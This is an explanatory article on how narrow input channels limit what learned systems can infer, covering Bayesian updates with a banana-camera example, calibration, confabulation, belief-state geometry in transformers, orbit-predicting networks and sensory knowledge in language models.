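# How narrow input channels shape a learned system's world model and its confabulation

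## Input channels, world models and confabulation: the basic ideas

A learned system gets most of its behaviour from experience rather than from hand-written rules. Neural networks and brains are both learned systems. An input channel is any route by which information about the world reaches the system, such as a camera, a microphone, a nerve, a body of text, an uploaded file or a search tool. A channel is narrow when it leaves out, blurs or no longer updates information that the task needs, so narrowness depends on the task as well as the hardware. For example, a black-and-white camera is narrow for sorting fruit by ripeness but adequate for counting it.

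Channels can be narrow during learning or during use. Training-time narrowness means that the data a system learned from lacked a kind of information, a range of situations or recent events. Run-time narrowness means that an input the system learned to use is missing or degraded when it has to answer or act. The two need different repairs. A system that never saw a green banana in training needs new training data rather than a cleaner lens, but more data won't help if the lens cap is on. Both kinds can occur together, as when a car whose training footage contained no fog drives into fog, which also obscures its cameras.

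Training data can also be narrow because it contains a fact too rarely for the system to learn it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, studied this for language models, the networks behind chatbots, which first learn by predicting the next word of a text. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved that after this first stage a model gets arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, wrong at a rate of at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should make up at least roughly 20% of birthdays. This holds even if the text contains no errors. Models make few such errors on country capitals, because each one appears many times.

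### World models and priors

A world model is internal structure that lets a system predict or infer states of the world beyond its present input. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) acknowledges this and defines a world model as a compressed model, built with finite computing power, of how the physical world changes from one state to another. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses the term for internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. The working definition above is broader than both because it must also cover networks that predict only strings of symbols.

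Researchers often test whether a network contains such structure by using a probe, a simple readout fitted to the network's internal activity. If the probe recovers facts about the world that the input does not state, the network must encode them in some form. *Beyond World Models* describes a test in which a linear probe recovered the position on a game board after every move.

Most systems observe only part of the world at a time. The standard formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state is hidden and each observation reveals some of it. The system maintains a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world, and updates it with each new observation. The prior is what the system expects before it processes the current input, and it comes from training and earlier observations. The Shanghai team assumes, without proving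 it, that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalise, and that better architecture and more computing power only help it approach that limit.

A narrower claim does have a proof. Write W for the state of the world, X for the input and Y for the output. If the output depends on the world only through the input, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data processing inequality. In words, processing cannot add information about the world that the input lacked. It can make information easier to use, as when a contrast filter brings out a shape that the eye had missed, but the shape was already in the picture.

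A network can often turn a blurred picture into a sharp one without breaking this rule, because the extra detail comes from its training data. That data is a second input and has to be counted on the right-hand side of the inequality along with the blurred picture. Training gives the network knowledge of how such pictures usually look, but no information about the particular scene. Where the measurements leave part of that scene undetermined (the null space, in image reconstruction), the network can fill it in only from what was typical in its training data.

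### A worked example: bananas in fog

Suppose that 90% of the bananas in a shop are yellow and 10% are green, and that a camera labels each one. In clear air the label is correct 95% of the time for either colour. Out of 1,000 bananas, 100 are green, and the camera labels 95 of them "green". It also mislabels 45 of the 900 yellow ones. That makes 140 "green" readings, of which 95 are right. Bayes' rule, which combines a prior with the reliability of new evidence, gives the same answer:

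P(green | "green") = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 68%

A "green" reading from a camera that is right 95% of the time therefore justifies only 68% confidence that the banana is green. Yellow bananas are so common that even a small error rate produces many false "green" readings.

Now fog drifts in, and the label is correct only 55% of the time:

P(green | "green") = (0.55 × 0.10) / (0.55 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.90) = 0.055 / 0.460 ≈ 12%

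The word on the screen is the same, but it now gives almost no information. Without a camera, the answer is the prior, 10%. The table adds the "yellow" readings and a second shop, where half the bananas are green.

| Camera | Reading | Chance of green, first shop (10% green) | Chance of green, second shop (50% green) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | "green" | 68% | 95% |
| Clear | "yellow" | 0.6% | 5% |
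| Fog | "green" | 12% | 55% |
| Fog | "yellow" | 8% | 45% |
| None | none | 10% | 50% |

Mutual information can be used to measure the loss. In the first shop, the uncertainty about a banana's colour is 0.47 bits. On average, a clear reading removes 0.30 bits of this uncertainty and a foggy reading removes about 0.003. By the data processing inequality, no software that works only from the foggy readings can recover more than those 0.003 bits about a particular banana.

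### Calibration and abstention

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the usual test: among the predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct. A system with no camera that answers "10% green" for every banana in the first shop is perfectly calibrated, since 100 in every 1,000 are green. Answering from the prior can therefore be as well calibrated as answering from a good camera, but it is less useful because every banana gets the same answer.

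The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the banana was green, 0 if not), so lower is better. In the first shop, a clear camera, properly interpreted, scores 0.036, and the prior alone scores 0.090. Foggy readings, properly discounted, score just under 0.090. But a system that treats foggy readings as clear scores 0.24, almost as bad as answering "50%" every time, which scores 0.25. It would do far better using the prior alone. This is why it matters that a system can tell whether an input is present and good enough to rely on, an ability called channel monitoring.

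Current AI models vary widely in calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model picked 100 that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, then attempted them. The researchers discarded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly posed. For the other 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered 50% for every problem. The estimates still had some value for ranking the problems, since a solved problem had received a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Part of the gap between the estimates and the results may come from the study's design, because choosing problems that a model rates highly tends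 to select ones it overrates.

On a different task, spotting AI-generated portraits, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models from June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. The leading July models were nearly calibrated. The average confidence of gpt-5.6-sol, from the same 5.6 Sol line as the conjecture-solver, exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Good calibration on one task is evidently weak evidence of good calibration on another. Accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models scored worse than a random guesser with calibrated confidence, as in the foggy camera example.

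A language model's apparent confidence also depends on where one looks for it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities a model assigns to words, the confidence it states in a sentence, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can disagree. For example, when a model is asked for a birthday that never appeared in its training data, its internal probabilities may be spread evenly over the calendar, which is the right prior. If it then draws one date and states it as plain fact, the answer omits that uncertainty and will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

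Abstention, which means declining to answer or act because the evidence is insufficient, is one way to express that uncertainty. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and an error loses L points, then answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues build this rule into their proposed tests. At L = 1 the threshold is 50%, and a clear "green" reading in the first shop exceeds it. At L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and the same reading falls below it. "Yellow" with no camera has a 90% chance of being right, which exceeds both thresholds, so a missing input does not always justify abstaining.

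OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that made-up answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. This is true in principle, but in practice it works only if the model's uncertainty is a fair guide to its errors, which it was not for the conjectures, and if the usual test scoring stops rewarding guesses.

### Confabulation and hallucination

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients who made false statements they believed were true, which he called "pseudo-reminiscences" and later psychiatrists, including Wernicke and Kraepelin, called confabulation (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011, *Confabulations (I)*). In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, Kopelman (2023) describes a typical case of a 61-year-old man in a London hospital in the early 2000s who said that the year was 1976 and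 that he was 42. Because such patients don't mean to deceive and don't know that anything is wrong, the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch called confabulation an "honest lie".

In learned systems generally, confabulation is content that a system supplies from its prior and presents as if it had been observed or remembered, with no intent to deceive. Confabulated content can be true. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues the same for human memory: a memory is confabulated because it lacks the proper causal link to the past, and it may still happen to be true. Confabulation can also be nonverbal. For example, a patch of a medical image that software has filled in looks just like a patch that the scanner measured.

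*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, defines confabulation differently, as confidently stated content that is erroneous or false, and treats "hallucination" as the colloquial word for it. If a system with no camera reports "I see a yellow banana" 1,000 times in the banana shop, it confabulates by NIST's definition only the 100 times the banana is green, but all 1,000 times if we go by where the content came from. NIST's definition is easier to score, but it leaves the fault unrecorded whenever the prior happens to be right, which is when users learn to trust the system.

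Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" even more narrowly. They put the same question to a model in many phrasings and settings. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original mistake a "semantic illusion", like the mistake people make when they answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call it confabulation and suspect that the knowledge is missing or out of reach. The test helps decide whether a model needs new information or just a better question. However, it sorts errors by how consistently they persist across versions, and cannot establish whether an answer came from evidence or from expectation.

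Hallucination is the wider term in machine learning for fluent or realistic output that the input or the facts do not support. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, each gave a different expansion that was specific and wrong, including one that named a closed-end investment fund. Researchers use the term loosely. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

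### Three errors

Confabulation proper is reporting the prior as something seen. For example, a system whose camera is unplugged might output "The picture shows a yellow banana." In the first shop, it will be right about the colour nine times in ten, and a stated confidence of 90% would be well calibrated. But the claim that there was a picture is false. An ordinary accuracy test will barely detect this, so a better test is to remove the picture and see whether the report changes. A system that answers "No picture arrived, but about 90% of the bananas here are yellow" uses the same prior and gives the same number without confabulating.

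Treating a foggy reading as clear is a different fault, because the system did receive a reading. It gives a 68% chance that the banana is green when the correct figure is 12%. In the first shop, fog produces 460 "green" readings per 1,000 bananas, so the system expects about 312 of those 460 bananas to be green, but only 55 are. To correct this, the system needs to detect the fog, since more knowledge of bananas would not help.

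The last error is to carry the 90% prior into the second shop, where half the bananas are green. Even if the camera is clear and the system knows exactly how reliable it is, the system gives green a 68% probability after a "green" reading, when 95% is right. With no camera, it gives green 10% when the right figure is 50%. The error comes from expectations formed in another shop, not from an invented observation or a misjudged reading. This is training-time narrowness, and training on a few crates of local bananas would correct it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense draw a related distinction between uncertainty from an ambiguous input, for which they recommend abstention, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which more training or a search can reduce.

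These errors can also occur together. If a system arrives in the second shop with its camera unplugged and reports a yellow banana in view, at 90% confidence, it has both made up an observation and relied on the wrong prior. The nine cases are small networks that predict a partly hidden process, language models that learn about the senses only through text, software that reconstructs images from too few measurements, robots that predict the future without touch or with too little experience, vision-language models asked about an image they were not given, speech recognisers given silent audio, chatbots without access to current information, cars driving by camera in glare and fog, and brains that lose a sense.

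## Small networks that predict a partly hidden process

In the banana shop, the colour of one banana had no bearing on the next, but most inputs arrive in sequences, and earlier ones carry information about what is hidden now. The standard simple description of such a process is the hidden Markov model, which has a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and either moves to a new state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees only the symbols. Because researchers write these processes themselves, they can calculate exactly how much the symbols reveal about the hidden state and check a network against the answer, which nobody can do for a chatbot trained on the web.

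Suppose a worker takes bananas from one of two crates and passes them one at a time in front of a camera. The bananas in crate A are 90% yellow and 10% green, and those in crate B are half yellow and half green. After each banana, the worker has a 20% chance of switching crates. The camera reads every colour correctly, but the crates are out of view.

The best an observer can do is keep a belief over the hidden states, known as a belief state. Write it as a row of probabilities, η. For each symbol x, let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. After x appears, the new belief is

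η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of the numerator and makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule again, with an extra step for the movement between states.

From crate A, a green banana and no switch has probability 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and a green banana and a switch has 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. From crate B, the figures are 0.40 for staying and 0.10 for switching. Start at 50–50. A green banana arrives:

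A: 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09

B: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.21

Dividing by the total, 0.30, gives a 30% chance that the next banana comes from crate A and 70% that it comes from crate B. Then a second green banana arrives:

A: 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.094

B: 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.286

The total is now 0.380, and the belief becomes 25% and 75%.

| Seen so far | Crate A | Crate B | Chance that the next banana is green |
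| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Green | 30% | 70% | 38% |
| Green, green | 25% | 75% | 40% |
| Green, yellow | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Green, green, one banana unseen | 35% | 65% | 36% |

The second green banana moved the belief much less than the first. However many green bananas arrive in a row, the belief in crate B levels off at about 77%, because the worker may have just switched crates. The channel sets this limit, so even an ideal observer could not exceed it. When a banana passes unseen, the belief moves back towards 50–50. A good predictor whose camera has failed should therefore become less sure with each step until only its prior is left.

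### What a network extracts from the symbols

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states inside a small transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. They trained it on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. The published probabilities imply that the process keeps its state 90% of the time and emits a symbol matching its new state 85% of the time. The network had four layers and a window of ten symbols, and its only task was to predict the next symbol. The symbols were the only information about the states in its training data.

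The team then ran every possible input through the trained network and used the update formula to calculate the correct belief for each. At the last layer, the network's activity at each position is a list of 64 numbers, a. The team fitted a single linear map from this list to the three probabilities of the belief, b:

b ≈ W a + c

with the same W and c for every input.

Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The correct beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal in this triangle, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because the update formula for each symbol squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The three possible symbols produce three copies, and the next symbol produces three copies of the result. When Shai and colleagues plotted the output of their linear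 map, they got the same fractal.

A readout that uses 64 numbers can find patterns by chance, so the team ran two checks. The readout still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the fractal as the target but breaks its link to the network's activity, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved.

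Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), however, describe a weakness of Mess3 as a test in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. In this process, the beliefs and the probabilities of the next symbol are linear functions of each other. With the 2024 numbers, the probability that the next symbol is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state. A network that stored only accurate probabilities for the next symbol would therefore show the same fractal.

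A stricter test needs pasts that give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. A process that keeps repeating 0, then 1, then a random bit produces such pasts. An observer who joins midway and sees 0, 1 can work out that a random bit comes next, followed by a 0. An observer who sees 1, 0 also faces even odds for the next symbol, but the chance of a 0 after that is one in four. A network scored only on the next symbol still does better in the long run if it distinguishes these pasts, because the difference affects a later prediction.

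Shai and colleagues ran such a test with a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between the next-symbol odds (0.31). So the network kept information that its next prediction did not need. The pattern appeared only when the team combined all the layers, so a probe of any one layer would have missed it.

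Large language models do something similar with processes that are new to them. Balcells and colleagues prompted six open models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 processes. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. After that, linear readouts from the best layer recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. But on four representative processes, the 9-billion-parameter model predicted only about as well as an observer who uses the last four to eleven symbols, so its internal activity contained more information about the process than its predictions reflected.

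The same team also overwrote the belief in the models' activity at the last ten positions. The predictions shifted to fit the inserted belief, but inserting a random belief had no such effect. The 2024 experiments had not tested whether the models use the structure, and this result is evidence that they do. It isn't conclusive, because a belief includes the odds for the next symbol, and those alone could cause the shift. The high R² values are also somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, since symbol sequences with no long-range pattern produced surprisingly high values too.

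*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary language, in which an eight-state variable was hidden in natural-looking text. A linear readout from a network trained on the text recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief. But a control network that had seen the eight states equally often came within about 0.08 of its R². Most of the readout's accuracy therefore required information about which state was active, but little about how one state leads to another.

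### Why some hidden states merge

Suppose crate A is really two crates from different farms, with the same mix of colours, and the worker picks between them at random. The camera's view is unchanged, and every future sequence of colours has the same probability whichever farm the current banana came from. The two hidden states are therefore equivalent for prediction, and a network trained on the colours gains nothing by representing them separately.

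Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same stream of symbols. Shai and colleagues expect a trained network to represent beliefs over the states of the smallest one. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested an extreme case in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They used processes for which any hidden Markov model needs infinitely many states, but which a more general kind of mathematics, borrowed from quantum theory, can describe with a few numbers. The networks were ordinary software, yet their activity mapped linearly onto this compact description, and more accurately than onto a finite approximation. Transformers and recurrent networks arrived at the same geometry, though this agreement is easier to get than agreement between networks trained on different types of data.

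Such a network models the stream, including only the parts of the world that affect it. If someone later trains the network to name the farm, its answers can reflect how common each farm is in the new labels but nothing about a particular banana, so a confident answer that one came from the northern farm would be confabulation.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Planetary motion is a harder test, because scientists already know what causes it. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a force that pulls each planet towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on data like Kepler's learns anything like Newton's law.

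A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position of bodies in 10 million simulated solar systems, using only their positions recorded at regular intervals. On systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stayed where it was.

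The team devised the inductive bias probe to examine what underlies the network's predictions. A network's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to extrapolate when it has little data. The researcher starts with a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. For planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researcher creates many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each one (continues its training on the new data). All the copies then make predictions for further inputs. If the network's bias is towards the candidate, each copy should give matching answers to inputs with the same state, and should often give different answers to inputs with different states.

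For the orbits, the team used 100 datasets of 100 examples each and compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The copies matched the oracle poorly. The network tended to give similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict forces. It was given the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed on a larger set of simulated systems. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. When the oracle made the predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

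The predictions failed to follow the way force changes with distance, even though the input contained that information. The input did lack the absolute size of the force, because a planet much lighter than its star follows practically the same path whatever its own mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by rescaling the forces in the solar-system test. In the larger test, they supplied two true force readings from each test system, which is enough to fix the missing constant.

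Othello shows the problem more clearly. The team trained networks on lists of moves, which fully determine the board. Nearly all of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. Yet after fine-tuning to output the board, a network often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. In the probe, too, the networks gave more similar answers for different boards when those boards allowed the same moves.

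This goes further than merging the two farms. Two boards with the same legal moves now can allow different moves later, so a perfect predictor has to distinguish them, and the list of moves contains the information to do so. Shai and colleagues note that other researchers have used probes to recover the board from Othello networks. The distinction may therefore be present in a network's activity but have little influence on what the network learns next.

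### Tokens and windows

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how positions entered the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, an entry in the network's vocabulary. A bin is about 2 million kilometres wide, which is small on the scale of a solar system, so rounding loses little information. More is lost because each token starts as a random list of numbers, which doesn't encode the order of the bins. Bins 3,000 and 3,001 are at first as unrelated as bins 3,000 and 6,000, and the network has to learn which bins are neighbours.

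The released orbit network only partly encoded the true coordinates. A linear readout from the tokens recovered them with an R² of about 0.86, and in the recovered coordinates a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a distorted map is a poor basis for learning it.

Tokenization is thus itself an input channel, and finer tokens don't necessarily widen it. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map, 1 − R², grew with the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of training data to the power 1.15. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by only about 2.2. Finer bins therefore give more precise positions but a worse map, unless the data grows faster than the vocabulary.

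Plain numerical coordinates avoid the problem, but they let small errors build up as the network predicts from its own earlier predictions. Simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. The team largely fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training. With both methods well tuned, plain coordinates beat tokens at every amount of data the team tried.

Newton's law still did not appear. What finally produced it was a shorter window. Newton's equations need only the last two positions, because for short time steps

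next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line. The acceleration bends its path towards the star, and it is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network with a window of two positions therefore has to compute something like the force. With 100 positions it has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to the past and continue along the curve. Linear readouts showed that the networks did roughly this:

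| Window | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Windows of intermediate length gave results between these two. Predictions also improved with longer windows, which the team attributed to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points.

Newton's law is the more general model. It covers a comet that passes the sun once and never returns, which no ellipse can fit, and with one added term it covers a spacecraft firing its engine. So a narrower window may yield the more general model, though with less accuracy on familiar orbits. But the team only conjectured that their two-position network would handle unfamiliar situations better, and every orbit in their data was an ellipse.

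The result also depends on all the simulated stars having the same mass, which meant that two positions were enough to determine the next one. Where stars vary in mass, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions give a planet's velocity but not the strength of the pull on it, so a network would need at least a third. Shortening the window helped because it removed history that the task did not need and that made a shortcut possible. If the masses had varied, a two-position window would also have removed information the network needed, and the network could only have filled in a typical star's mass from its prior.

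### Reading the force without retraining

Fine-tuning may also have distorted the original result. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) but left the trained network unchanged. A linear readout from one of its deeper layers tracked the true force in unfamiliar systems with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation was only 0.45 for a readout from the raw positions, so the network's processing accounted for much of the accuracy. After full fine-tuning on forces, the correlation was 0.05.

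The team blamed the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Training on it weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but left its encoding of mass intact. If the team is right, the test itself introduced narrow training data. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In a simulated supernova that the networks had failed to predict, linear readouts of the energy never exceeded a correlation of 0.21, but fine-tuning raised it to 0.71. This happened because a large network can learn the new task from scratch.

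This weakens the claim that the orbit network contained no trace of Newton's law, but much of Vafa and colleagues' case still holds. They wanted to know how a network handles a new task, and whatever this one had encoded about forces did not help it there. A correlation of 0.91 also corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, well below the 0.999 from the two-position window, although the two experiments used different data.

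Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to improve orbit networks that use tokens by adding angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as a training target. Over five training runs, this cut the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–sun distances). Supplying velocities and masses as inputs, without the extra target, cut it to 0.23. Results varied a lot between runs, but the apparent failure to learn physics was probably due in part to missing input.

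Forces were still hard to predict. After fine-tuning on a few force labels, the best version's predicted directions scored 0.54 on average, where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. The network with the most accurate forecasts conserved angular momentum less well than some of the others, so even here accuracy did not guarantee sound physics.

### What good prediction proves

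Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The belief-state experiments support a version of this. An optimal predictor must distinguish all pasts that lead to different futures, and the small networks came close to doing so. But this requirement applies only to near-perfect prediction of a particular stream, and it does not determine which of several equivalent descriptions a network uses.

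If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity can be calculated from its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. A network that fits ellipses and one that computes forces can therefore make identical predictions for every planet in the training data, so scores on that data can't distinguish them. Vafa and colleagues relate this to what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, where many different models fit the same data about equally well.

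A high prediction score is evidence only about distinctions that the input contains and the test exercises. The training data here was arguably too limited, since fitting ellipses would have failed in training too if the data had included spacecraft that fire their engines. To learn more, researchers have to change the conditions, or alter a network's internal activity and check whether its predictions change accordingly, as Balcells and colleagues did with beliefs.

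## Language models that know the senses only through text

Language models also predict sequences, but of words, which can describe anything people talk about, including sensations. Text is therefore a much wider channel than a stream of banana colours, though still too narrow for some tasks. Suppose writers call two shades of banana "yellow" and never describe them differently. A network trained only on their text can't learn to distinguish the shades, for the same reason that a network trained on colours couldn't distinguish two farms with the same mix of bananas.

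Much of what text teaches about the senses comes from context. According to the distributional hypothesis, words with similar meanings appear in similar sentences. A model that predicts missing words can use this to learn that "crimson" is close to "scarlet" without a picture of either. Opposites are harder to tell apart, because words like "wet" and "dry" fit the same sentences about towels. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BERT, an early text-only model. In a sentence about hummingbirds with a word missing, BERT gave a 47% probability that they are the "largest" birds in the world and 13% that they are the "smallest". More training text can fix such an error, but only if somebody has written the fact down, and writers often leave out what readers already know, such as what the hips do when someone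 climbs a stair.

### Rating words by sense

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features that don't involve a particular sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience something through each of six senses, including interoception (the sense of the body's internal state), and through actions with each of five parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it, or through actions of the torso.

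The team gave four models almost the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had been trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro had also been trained on images. When asked how much "you" experience a word through the senses, a model would answer that it had no biological body, so the team changed "you" to "human beings". The original answer was correct, and a rating of 4 out of 5 for the model's own experience of smelling flowers would have been confabulation. The new question avoids this problem because a model can answer it from knowledge about people.

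People also disagree about such ratings, so the team compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with each other. The table counts the features on which the team found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensory features (of 7) | Sensory features (of 6) | Motor features (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
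| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the four models succeeded in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory features, 4 of 24 for sensory ones and 2 of 20 for motor ones. All the sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4.

A second analysis compared words on several features at once. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, for example, but pasta is closer to noodles when taste and appearance are also considered. The team measured how well each model's arrangement of the words matched those of individual people. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor features. For the two Google models, it was about 0.24 lower for sensory features, and no lower for motor features than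 for sensory ones. On average, the correlation fell from non-sensory to sensory to motor features, but not in even steps for either company's models.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement is hard for language models. Text may describe it less often, or people may learn it mainly by moving. Their data can't separate these explanations, and more text could help with the first problem but not the second.

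These ratings test a limited kind of knowledge. A model can correctly rate bananas as highly visual without knowing that they are yellow. The team also collected the OpenAI ratings in mid-2023, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are now many generations behind, so their scores may greatly understate what a model can learn from text.

### Whether pictures help

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was largest on features that human ratings link with vision, such as touch and how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of a feature's link with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, but only 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but it also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues describe this analysis as a pilot. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text without images, performed about as well as GPT-4,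 so better training on text may account for much of GPT-4's gain.

Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in October 2025 by testing text-only models against vision-language models built on them. Their first test used 349 sets of three sensory words, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model got a set right if its internal representation of the first word was closer to the synonym than to the opposite. The second test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as whether frying or steaming fish is louder. Guessing would score 50% on the first test and 25% on the second.

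| Text-only model | Version with image training | Sensory words | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | VisualBERT | 72% → 64% | not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 58% → 58% | 38% → 42% |
| Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 67% → 67% | 43% → 46% |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 63% → 63% | 49% → 51% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | not tested | 62% → 64% |

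Training on images made almost no difference to results on the sensory words, except in VisualBERT, which did worse. The same training raised the question scores by 2.3 percentage points on average. Many of the failures involved opposites. For example, most models placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", probably because the words look alike and appear in similar sentences.

CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to their captions, scored 75% on visual words, the best result of any model, but only 65% on words for the other senses. Pictures can therefore improve a model's grasp of visual words, but the benefit may depend on how the model learns from them.

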